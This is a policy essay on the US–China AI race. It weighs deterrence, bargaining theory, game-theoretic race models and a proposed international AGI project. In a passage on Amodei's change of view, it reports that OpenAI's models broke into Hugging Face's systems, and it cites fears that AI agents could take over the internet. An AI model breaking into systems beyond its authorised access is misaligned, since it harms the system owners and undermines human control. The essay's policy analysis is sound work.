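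An agreement could lower the risk by settling in advance which projects each side would treat as a threat. Inspections would make a rival less likely to bomb a data centre that was only running a consumer chatbot. But Hendrycks and colleagues think the basic standoff doesn't require a lengthy treaty, only that governments recognise their position. An American official who found MAIM convincing might therefore choose deterrence over a broad agreement.

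Critics doubt the standoff would be stable, because it requires red lines that outsiders can monitor and rivals able and willing to carry out their threats. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for foreign governments to spy on the projects and sabotage them. If defences improved beyond that point, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, missiles would be the only threat left. They also point out that better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers manage without giant data centres, so sabotage could only delay progress.

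The threat of sabotage or attack is less persuasive to the country in front than to others. The best American models do much better than Chinese ones in tests of cyber attack, so Washington might expect to do more sabotage than it suffered. A missile strike on American soil would risk nuclear war, which Beijing has strong reason to avoid. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government facing permanent subjection might accept that risk and hope to keep the war limited. So the danger would be greatest if Beijing believed that an American project was close to success.

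### Keeping dangerous AI from third parties

Washington and Beijing both have reason to fear terrorists with advanced AI. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise, released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could guide a similar group through making a much deadlier weapon, and report that some systems without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests. They expect attackers to keep the advantage in biology, where an engineered disease can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure. Power and water systems are also vulnerable to attack because their operators may leave known software flaws unfixed for years.

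The United States cannot stop the spread of dangerous models alone. American companies can put safeguards on their own models, but the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A joint rule against releasing the most dangerous models would therefore give the United States protection that its lead does not. The rule would not have to shrink that lead, because China would accept the same limit.

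But China would have to want such a rule, and open models are its main way of winning users abroad. Developing countries might see the rule as another way of denying them technology, as Pakistan complained at the Security Council in September. Some Americans doubt that the danger is serious. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) cites research that AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. McBride and Thierer wrote in January 2025, long before British and American testers measured the hacking ability of the open-weight Kimi K3. Those tests make such doubt harder to justify, at least for cyber attacks.

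### Fixing the rules before the lead fades

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that a leading state can have reason to restrain itself even without the threat of catastrophe. In *After Victory* (2001), he studied the settlements that followed the major wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945, as well as the end of the Cold War. A state that comes out of such a war far stronger than the rest can dominate them, leave them to themselves or offer them a bargain he calls *strategic restraint*. The leader accepts limits on its power and works through institutions in which the others have a say. In return, they accept an order that largely suits the leader.

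Each side gives something up. The leader forgoes some immediate gains, but it spends less on forcing others to comply, and the rules may outlast its superiority. Weaker states get some protection against being dominated or abandoned, but only if breaking its promises would hurt the leader. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at making such promises because other countries can watch and influence how they make decisions. His main example of success is the American settlement after 1945, which included NATO and new economic institutions.

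The leader has the most to gain from this bargain when its power is at its peak and it expects to decline. Suppose the United States is three months ahead and can get rules that favour it. If it expects China to catch up within a year, today's terms are the best it will get. If it expects its lead to grow to nine months by then, it should wait, because China will have less to bargain with. By the same reasoning, China should offer more now if it expects to fall further behind. If each country expects to gain on the other, neither will be in a hurry to settle.

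The American advantage in chips looks likely to last, which is a reason to wait, but the gap between the two countries' best models is small enough to favor reaching an agreement soon. Officials who give more weight to chips will see little point in Ikenberry's bargain.

Amodei's proposals show how hard it is to offer restraint to a rival while trying to stay ahead. He wants democratic countries to agree on a slower pace and then seek coordination with China, and he argues that this need not sacrifice the American lead. The same essay asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, and Beijing criticized the plan in those terms. In Ikenberry's account, weaker states accepted the leader's rules because the leader also accepted limits on itself. A slowdown that left export controls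 in place would offer China little of that restraint.

The comparison with 1945 also has limits. The countries that accepted American leadership then were exhausted by war, and many needed American money and protection, while China needs neither. In Ikenberry's account, a large part of what the leading country offers others is a say in its policy, but the current administration refuses to let other governments vote on its AI policy.

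### Who would control it at home?

Winning could also endanger the political system the race was supposed to defend. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to overpower foreign armies would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over other Americans. Those people might work for one company or one part of the security establishment. At present, anyone planning a coup needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, who can refuse illegal orders. An AI that did the soldiers' work would remove this obstacle unless its developers had built it to refuse such orders too. A race makes such precautions less likely because it requires speed and secrecy and leaves the public little chance to object.

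A supporter of racing can answer that a Chinese victory would certainly threaten American democracy, while an American one might not. It is also unclear that an agreement would protect American democracy. A joint international project would concentrate power too, and foreign inspectors could do little about an American president who misused AI at home. Congress could pass laws dividing control of the most powerful systems without any other country's consent, though a slowdown would give it more time to write them.

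This reason has a political weakness that the others lack, because the officials who would negotiate an agreement are among those who would gain power if the United States won alone. Members of Congress and voters have more reason to worry about this than a president does.

### The case for racing

The case for racing starts from the belief that somebody will build very powerful AI regardless of any treaty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, wrote in 2024 that countries with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it. If he is right, a democracy that gives up its lead risks its citizens' freedom by trusting an authoritarian rival, which would be reckless even if the rival were more likely than not to keep its word.

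McBride and Thierer think the leading country probably would not want an agreement. They argue that governments break their legal commitments when their security is threatened, and that AI safety agreements will never bind illiberal states. Checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments are very unlikely to grant. Countries also disagree on what "safe" or "fair" AI means, and an international rule about what AI may do could limit speech that the US Constitution protects. An agreement would therefore slow the country that obeyed it while others caught up or moved ahead. A weaker American industry would also leave China freer to set the terms in the developing world.

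A long lead can also make AI safer. A country that is a year ahead can stop for six months to repair a dangerous system and still be ahead. If it gives up that lead in an agreement, it can't stop without letting its rival pass, unless it trusts the rival to stop too. Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people will die during any slowdown who would otherwise have lived.

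Trump made the case more briefly in September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed a coordinated slowdown. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). He also said that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen.

The case for racing is very strong if the alternative is a treaty without inspections. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to restrain bids for superintelligence, consider such a treaty toothless. The case is less convincing if the alternative is a limit on the very largest projects. McBride and Thierer expected falling costs to let many more developers do advanced training, which would make monitoring much harder. That has happened for models a few months behind the frontier, but frontier training still requires enormous data centres,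 which are visible from space. The safety argument for racing also requires a longer lead than the United States has now. With a lead of about three months, the country could not pause for long, and a government committed to winning would be reluctant to pause at all.

Some people accept much of this case and still want an agreement. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. He had changed his mind by September, partly because recent progress had been so fast and partly because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei nonetheless rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. His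 company competes with Chinese laboratories, so he has a commercial as well as a strategic reason to support export controls.

### How much depends on superintelligence being near?

A government can want to keep hacking tools and biological weapons from terrorists without believing in superintelligence. Ikenberry's bargain doesn't require that belief either, since it applies to any advantage a leading country expects to lose. Both reasons would justify limited agreements even if AI progress slowed sharply.

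Loss of control is a danger with weaker AI systems as well as the most powerful ones. Katzke and Futerman's argument is about a system that could defeat armies, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks such a system is decades away. But the models that attacked Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, and Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident like that would harm the United States no matter which country was ahead. That risk is a reason for governments to adopt common testing standards and warn each other quickly, but a much weaker reason to stop development everywhere.

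The fear of a coup by whoever controls the winning system depends heavily on whether superintelligence, or something close to it, is near. The risk of a pre-emptive attack does too, but for that risk, what Chinese leaders believe matters more than what American officials believe. American officials who think superintelligence is a fantasy could still provoke an attack if they promised to win a race to it and Chinese leaders took them seriously.

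The case for racing also loses much of its urgency if superintelligence is far off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that unless winning brings a decisive advantage, the race has no end point and the losers can catch up later. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States may seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and McBride and Thierer's economic arguments would still support that policy. Evidence that superintelligence was close would therefore not be enough to make Washington want an agreement. It would make losing control more frightening, but it would also make winning look more valuable and encourage the leader to expect its advantage to grow soon.

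## When is an agreement worth more to the leader than its lead?

Game theorists put numbers on the fear of losing control of AI and on the prize for winning the AI race, then work out when the fear outweighs the prize. Nobody knows the right numbers, so these models can't settle whether the United States should sign an agreement. They are more useful for finding out which beliefs matter most and how a deal that would benefit both countries can still fail.

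### Racing or pausing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to create the first powerful AI, and later authors still start from this model. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. The teams' *enmity* runs from 0, where teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

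When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. A team that is 0.5 ahead of a bitter enemy takes half the possible precautions, and one that is 1 ahead takes all of them. This supports the argument that a long lead makes AI safer. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two bitter enemies whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% when neither team knows even its own capability to 67% when both teams know both capabilities.

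In that model a disaster is never worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, removed this limit and replaced the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. Their two countries, a leader and a follower, choose once and at the same time. The result depends on four quantities:

- the capability gap, which is how far the leader is ahead in compute, research and economic size;
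- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 to 1 (a safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − *W*);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, which both countries suffer whichever of them built it;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which is doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while one that pauses and wins has none. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of human control. The 15% figure is a reasonable guess, but the results depend heavily on it.

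If both countries adopt the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the capability gap. A country that races while its rival pauses gains speed. At σ = 0.1, this multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5, which would raise a follower's chance of winning from 20% to about 53%.

Roussel and colleagues then look for stable pairs of choices, in which neither country would do better by changing its choice alone. They find four "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes, because each country wants to do whatever the other does, much as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

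Their formulas give the following boundaries for a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1):

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 70% | *C* below 2.63 | 2.63 to 4.92 | never | above 4.92 |
| 80% | *C* below 2.95 | never | 2.95 to 3.14 | above 3.14 |
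| 90% | *C* below 0.97 | never | 0.97 to 3.66 | above 3.66 |

A *C* of 3 means that the gap between coming second and a catastrophe is three times the gap between winning and coming second. Someone who regards the loss of human control as the end of civilisation might choose a far higher value. Someone who thinks defeat by China would be nearly as bad as extinction would choose a value close to zero, and would race in every row of the table.

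### When the leader pauses and the follower races

Subversion is the most surprising of the four worlds, because the country with the best chance of winning is the one that pauses. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both countries race, a safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −2. Racing then gives the leader a 76.5% chance of winning safely and a 15% chance of catastrophe, for a value of 0.47. If the leader pauses alone, its chance of winning falls to 67%, but its own system would be safe. A catastrophe could then happen only if the follower won, so the risk falls to 5% and pausing is worth 0.57 to the leader.

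The follower has little to protect, because it would have only a 10% chance of winning if it joined the pause. Racing raises that chance to 33%. Even with the risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.18 to the follower, compared with 0.10 for pausing.

In such a world, the United States would stop and China would carry on, so American reluctance would not be the obstacle. There would also be room for a deal, since a joint pause is worth 0.90 to the leader, 0.33 more than pausing alone, and the follower would need only a little over 0.08 as compensation for stopping.

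All this requires a very large lead. Subversion almost disappears when the leader's chance of winning falls to 80%, and it does not occur below about 79%. Nobody knows how to convert a lead of three months, or seven times as much compute, into a chance of winning. By this reasoning, officials who are almost certain that America will win should be the most willing to pause if they also fear losing control of AI, but in practice the people most confident of an American victory tend to doubt that danger.

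The pause in these equations is also milder than a real halt. It slows both countries but doesn't change the leader's chance of building superintelligence first. A real halt, with one ceiling for everyone, would let China catch up, so the result is weak evidence of whether Washington would accept one. In the equations, one of the two countries always builds superintelligence, although σ is supposed to represent doubt about whether anyone can.

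A smaller prize makes pausing easier. With the leader at 80%, reducing *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cost at which both countries pause from 3.14 to 1.90. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives a reason to expect a smaller prize. He argues that AGI would not allow either a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against one, so even a country far ahead could not safely invade such a rival. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that governments act on what they believe about AI, true or not. A president who expected total victory would behave as though *W* were 1.

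More uncertainty has a similar effect. If σ doubles while the capability gap stays the same, the leader's chance of winning falls from 80% to 67%, and both countries pause once *C* passes about 1.35.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and the Bletchley Declaration and government testing institutes that followed. This is weak evidence about the United States today, because most of the official actions date from the Biden years and Trump does not share the concern.

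### Would a leader join an equal agreement?

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider whether a leader would join an agreement enforced through mechanisms built into AI chips. They give an equal agreement a value of 1. A country stays out if the value it places on winning, times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times its own chance of winning, exceeds 1. In their example, winning is worth at most 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%.

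Aarne and Petrie conclude that even a country with an 80% chance of winning might join. At exactly 1.5 and a 10% danger, however, the product is 1.08 and the leader narrowly refuses. It would join if it put the danger at 20%, or if the follower offered concessions that made the agreement worth a tenth more to it. They also treat defeat by a rival as equal to catastrophe, which they admit is unrealistic. Most governments would rather lose to other people than to a machine, which makes racing more attractive than these figures suggest.

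Two models from RAND, an American research organisation, support the general idea but are less informative about the leader. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) studies two identical countries, which tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. If the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers that accumulate over time and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

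### A bargain over the lead

In a negotiation, unlike in these games, the two sides can adjust the terms until both are satisfied. The following example of a bargain uses invented numbers and does not come from any of these papers.

Leadership in AI is worth 1 to the country that wins it. A race ends safely with probability 0.85, and the United States wins with probability 0.8. A catastrophe costs each country *C*. An agreement removes the danger and gives the United States a share *x* of the benefits of leadership, leaving 1 − *x* for China. Without an agreement, the two countries can expect:

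- United States: 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.15*C* = 0.68 − 0.15*C*
- China: 0.2 × 0.85 − 0.15*C* = 0.17 − 0.15*C*

The United States therefore accepts any share of at least 0.68 − 0.15*C*. China must keep at least 0.17 − 0.15*C*, so it accepts an American share of up to 0.83 + 0.15*C*. The deals between these limits make up the *bargaining range*, the deals that every party prefers to no deal. If *C* is 0.5, the range runs from 0.605 to 0.905.

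A country with an 80% chance of winning would thus settle for about 60% of the benefits, but it would accept an equal split only if *C* were at least 1.2. At moderate levels of fear, an American government can therefore rationally want an agreement and still refuse one that splits the benefits equally. Many governance plans offer an equal split because it is fair, but the leader compares it with what it expects to win.

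It may be unclear what holding 0.7 of leadership would mean, especially if whoever builds superintelligence first gets everything. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, considers the same difficulty with thrones and territory, and argues that governments can usually divide a prize indirectly, by paying money, linking it to other issues or drawing lots. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. For AI, a share could consist of revenue, access to chips or votes in a joint body. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that even when a prize is indivisible, there are deals that both sides prefer to a fight. However, the loser of a lottery may refuse to honour the result.

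The range changes with what each government believes:

| Beliefs, with *C* = 0.5 where a country accepts the danger | Least the US accepts | Most China concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept the danger | 0.605 | 0.905 |
| Only the United States accepts it | 0.605 | 0.80 |
| Only China accepts it | 0.80 | 0.905 |
| Neither accepts it | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If neither government believes in the danger, the range of agreements both would accept shrinks to a single point, because neither sees a benefit in avoiding the race. The range widens if even one of them believes in it. American scepticism would therefore not rule out an agreement, but China would have to accept terms that left the United States at least as well off as it would expect to be without one, assuming no danger. The more frightened country has more to lose if talks fail, so each has a reason to hide its fear.

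### When both countries expect to win

Fearon wrote about war, but his argument applies to any costly contest. Because fighting destroys things that both sides value, there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. He finds two good explanations for why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. The first is that they have private information about their strength or determination and reasons to misrepresent it. The second is that they can't commit to keeping a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to AI. It argues that together they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war, and that commitment is the larger problem.

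Private information can eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose both governments ignore the risk of catastrophe, and China puts its chance of winning at 0.5 while the United States still puts its own at 0.8. The United States wants a share of at least 0.8, but China will concede at most 0.5. The two estimates add up to 1.3, so no division can give both governments what they expect.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. It couldn't easily use this knowledge in the negotiations, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims, and revealing its plans could have made them fail. The Tsar's government refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

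Unreleased models could be a hidden strength, as the Japanese army was. An American laboratory might have models a year ahead of its public products, or a Chinese one might have found a way to manage with far fewer chips. Proving such an advantage to a rival could reveal how it was achieved. A country that admitted it was close to superintelligence might also invite sabotage, and a country that was behind could bluff.

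Both sides may expect to win even if neither has secrets. An American official can point to the lead in compute and a Chinese official to the narrow gap between models, using the same public figures. Fearon does not count such disagreement as a fully rational explanation, because rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, but it is quite plausible when a technology is this hard to forecast. A hard bargaining position may do little to correct the other side's mistake. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of winning a war because the other side refused to back down.

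Agreeing on the danger can make up for disagreeing about who is ahead. If both governments accept the 15% risk and set *C* at 0.5, China will concede up to 0.65 even if it still expects to win half the time. The United States will accept as little as 0.605, so a narrow range of possible deals reappears. With these estimates, a deal is possible whenever *C* is above 0.35.

### When a pause closes the gap

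A *commitment problem* is the difficulty of trusting a deal that a party will want to change once it has grown stronger. Suppose that *C* is 0.5, both governments accept the danger, and they agree on a share of 0.7 for the United States, well inside the original range. If the pause then lets China catch up, each country has an even chance of winning any new race. China can now expect 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.35 from racing, so it would concede at most 0.65 and demand new terms.

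Washington can foresee this before it signs. Fearon observes that a declining country may start a war because of "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect that rival to attack. His example is Germany in 1914, which feared Russia's growing power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that it would have little reason to keep the promise later. This kind of distrust can arise even when neither government is greedy or dishonest.

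Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the surplus, which is what the parties save by avoiding a fight. In the example, at *C* = 0.5, the two countries together expect 0.605 + 0.095 = 0.70 from a race and 1 from an agreement, so the surplus is 0.30. Parity raises what China can get by racing from 0.095 to 0.35, a shift of 0.255. Because this is smaller than the surplus, deals that give the United States between 0.605 and 0.65 can survive. If *C* is only 0.2, the surplus falls to 0.21 while the shift stays at 0.255. Bargaining then breaks down, because the United States would insist on at least 0.65 at the start and China would concede no more than 0.605 after catching up.

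Even under the surviving deals, the United States could end up with less than the 0.605 it would have expected from racing, ignoring anything it received before parity. After parity it would accept as little as 0.35 to avoid a new race, and China might push it down towards that figure by bargaining well.

Fearon suggests that a rising country can sometimes solve the problem by giving up some sources of its new strength. If China were catching up, for example, it might accept a lower limit on its computing power. The terms of a slowdown matter too, since halving both countries' pace doesn't bring parity the way a fixed ceiling does. The United States could also demand most of its benefits early, while it is still ahead.

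Chips are a particularly awkward concession, because they change the balance of power as well as rewarding the recipient. Fearon compares such concessions to strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more. Washington has a similar reason to refuse China's requests for looser chip controls, even if it would willingly trade something else for Chinese restraint.

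Powell shows that a series of concessions doesn't cause a breakdown if each one shifts the balance only slightly, but a large shift can. With *C* at zero, an increase of about 18 percentage points in China's chance of winning would be enough to destroy the bargain, while at 0.5 it would take about 35. Small chip sales probably wouldn't shift the balance that much, but handing over the design of a system that could improve itself might.

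### If the lead itself is what Washington wants

So far each government has cared only about its own benefits. If each also values every point of lead over the other at *k* points of its own benefit, the bargaining range narrows by a factor of 1 + 2*k*. At *C* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, the least the United States accepts rises from 0.605 to about 0.705, while the most China concedes falls from 0.905 to 0.805. As *k* grows, both limits approach 0.755. A government that cared only about its lead would ignore the catastrophe, which would hurt both countries equally.

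More generally, Snidal (1991) concluded in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two countries. The effect is much weaker if they were not already in a prisoner's dilemma, and weaker still with more than two competitors. One likely reason is that a country losing ground to one partner may gain on everyone else. A deal that narrowed the gap between the United States and China could still move both further ahead of other countries.

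Snidal's finding is only partly reassuring for AI, because two countries dominate the frontier, which is close to the case where relative gains most hinder cooperation. But if both governments came to fear losing control of AI so much that each would pause whenever the other did, they would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma, and relative gains would be a smaller obstacle. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Joseph Grieco objects that Snidal chose assumptions that let him avoid answering the realists' case.

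### Companies, parties and other countries

Every calculation above treats the United States and China as if each were one person with one set of preferences. A third country might build superintelligence while the two leaders paused, so an agreement could remove less of the danger than expected. More competitors also make a race more dangerous. In the simple case from Armstrong and colleagues where no team knows its capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% with two bitter enemies to 80% with five. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding countries to their model would leave less room for a pause.

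These models fit private companies poorly. Abraham and colleagues leave out companies' tactics and assume that governments guide their choices. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another as well as with Chinese laboratories, and each could lose customers by slowing down even if the United States as a whole would gain. A company's owners collect a large part of the prize but bear only a fraction of the cost of a catastrophe, so their *C* is smaller than the nation's unless the government makes up the difference through law or liability.

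Leaders also do not always weigh the interests of the whole country. Fearon deliberately set aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others bear the burden, though he thought such cases important. Powell shows how domestic politics can prevent a deal that would suit both nations. In his example, a governing faction is more likely to stay in power after winning a fight than after a settlement.

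This example combines his formula with the bargain above, with *C* set at zero. Suppose the president's party gets 80% of the national benefits when it holds power and 20% when it doesn't. The party has a 50% chance of staying in power under an agreement and a 70% chance after winning the race. The country would accept a share as low as 0.68, but the party needs about 0.84 and China will concede only 0.83, so the deal fails even though both countries would have gained from it. If voters rewarded an agreement as much as winning the race, the party would accept 0.68 too.

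## Can a plan keep the United States in front and still attract other countries?

A country that expects to win the AI race has little reason to accept an equal split, so some proposals offer the United States more than half. These proposals concede American leadership to get the United States to join, and try to offer other governments enough money, access or influence to bring them in too.

### Intelsat for AGI

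The most detailed plan of this kind is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Forethought calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that built a satellite network from the 1960s. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project because AGI would probably have mainly commercial uses.

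The project is meant to hold a temporary monopoly on developing AGI, so that it could pause for a few months without a rival overtaking it. It is also meant to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. Forethought leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to take part, although a Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in American data centres. Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei".

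Members would own the project in these shares:

- the United States, 52%;
- the other eight founders, 15% between them;
- all countries "in good standing", 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population;
- other governments, companies and individuals, 23%, which they would buy in stages.

Votes are based on shares, but only governments can vote. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training. To exceed it, a developer would need the project's approval and would have to let the project check that the model could not automate much AI research. A country outside the project stays in good standing if it respects the same limit and doesn't attack members. It then gets a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that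 refuse these terms lose all trade in AI.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. AGI would probably arrive sooner as a result. Forethought accepts this in return for a lead long enough for the project to slow down at the dangerous points.

Three safeguards are supposed to stop the United States from taking over the project. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, the leaders of all founding countries would have access to switches that shut the data centres down, and each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

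### Two votes

Suppose the members are deciding how many chips to order next year, a routine matter that needs a simple majority. The United States has 52% of the shares, so it can pass an order that every other government votes against and block any order it opposes.

Suppose Washington wants to publish the weights of an older model to compete with Chinese open-weight models abroad. This is a major decision, so it needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two thirds of the founding members.

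The difficulty of the first test depends on who has bought the 23% of shares for sale, because shares that companies hold carry no votes. The table is based on the assumptions that countries in good standing vote with their 10% and that "two thirds" means two thirds of the shares that can vote.

| Who holds the 23% for sale | American share of the votes | Further shares the US needs |
|---|---|---|
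| Governments | 52% | 14.7 points |
| Half governments, half companies | 59% | 7 points |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 67.5% | none |

If governments hold all of it, the United States and the other founders together have 67 of the 100 votes, just enough to release the weights over everyone else's objections. If companies hold it, the United States passes the first test alone.

The second test is harder for Washington to control. Six of the nine founders must agree, so the United States needs the support of five of its eight allies, and any four allies can block the release. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could do so if they voted together. If one of them sided with Washington, the United States could win with that country's vote and the votes of the four US intelligence partners.

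The draft treaty at the end of the plan leaves out this second test. With the 23% that companies hold, the United States could release weights, decide which countries are in good standing and amend the treaty without the support of a single ally. Any ally's lawyers would want the test restored.

The rule makes the plan less attractive to Washington, even with its 52%. Major decisions include when to deploy a model and what principles to train into it, so four allies could block the deployment of a finished model even though the United States had paid for most of it. The current administration has refused far weaker forms of foreign influence over its AI policy.

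### What allies can offer

Forethought gives Washington several reasons to share control, the first of which is money. It expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If countries in good standing get their 10% free, the United States would pay about 58% of the cost, or $580 billion, and others would pay the rest. But private investors already pay for American frontier AI, so the Treasury would save money only if the government had been planning to fund a project itself.

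Talent is another inducement. Foreign researchers may not want to help build AGI that only Washington controls, and some American researchers might be more willing to work for an international project and accept its strict security. Allies could also promise the project first access to advanced chips and refuse to supply countries outside the agreement. They could persuade ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that uses them, to expand production.

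The supply promise is probably worth the most to the United States, because neither company can expand its capacity quickly, even with more money. But American firms are already the largest customers for AI chips, so Washington would be giving allies a vote in exchange for a firmer hold on a supply it mostly has already.

### What allies can threaten

Forethought's plan therefore also relies on pressure. The other democracies would first form a coalition and then bargain with Washington together. Their threats would include withholding chipmaking equipment, closing their markets to American AI, forbidding their citizens to work on American projects and building a rival project.

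Equipment is the most serious of these. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and TSMC could not expand its production of the best chips for long without them. Refusing to sell new machines would take time to hurt because existing factories would keep running, but refusing to service the machines already installed would hurt sooner. South Korea could also withhold high-bandwidth memory.

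Washington is currently the one applying pressure. According to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026), a bill called the MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to copy American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment itself. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" but did not threaten to use ASML against Washington, which suggests that it does not intend to.

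A threat by the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea to sell more to China instead would be believable only if that government had already given up on its alliance with the United States. All three depend on American protection. The Dutch have also never let ASML ship EUV machines to China, and doing so would help the rival that most worries their main military ally.

Closing markets would cost American companies money, but it would also deprive the allies' own businesses of the best models. Lately, European governments have feared losing access to those models more than they have wanted to refuse it. Caudron says in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that Washington cut off European access to the newest Anthropic models on 12 June 2026. A scenario published the day before, *Europe 2031*, had warned that such a cutoff would bring economic ruin. Caffarra (2026) objects in *‘Middle Power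 Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* that people who accept this story will concede almost anything for American models, including cheap energy and easy permits for American data centres. The concessions she describes would come from Europe, which suggests that its bargaining position is weak.

A ban on working for American projects would be even harder to enforce, since researchers could move to the United States and eventually become citizens.

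Airbus, the European joint venture that now has most of the market for jet airliners, is the precedent for a rival project. It took about three decades to overtake Boeing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) finds that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that middle powers can keep some freedom of choice by working together. A coalition could also buy as many chips as possible and offer to use them only in a joint project, but it would need American licences for many of them.

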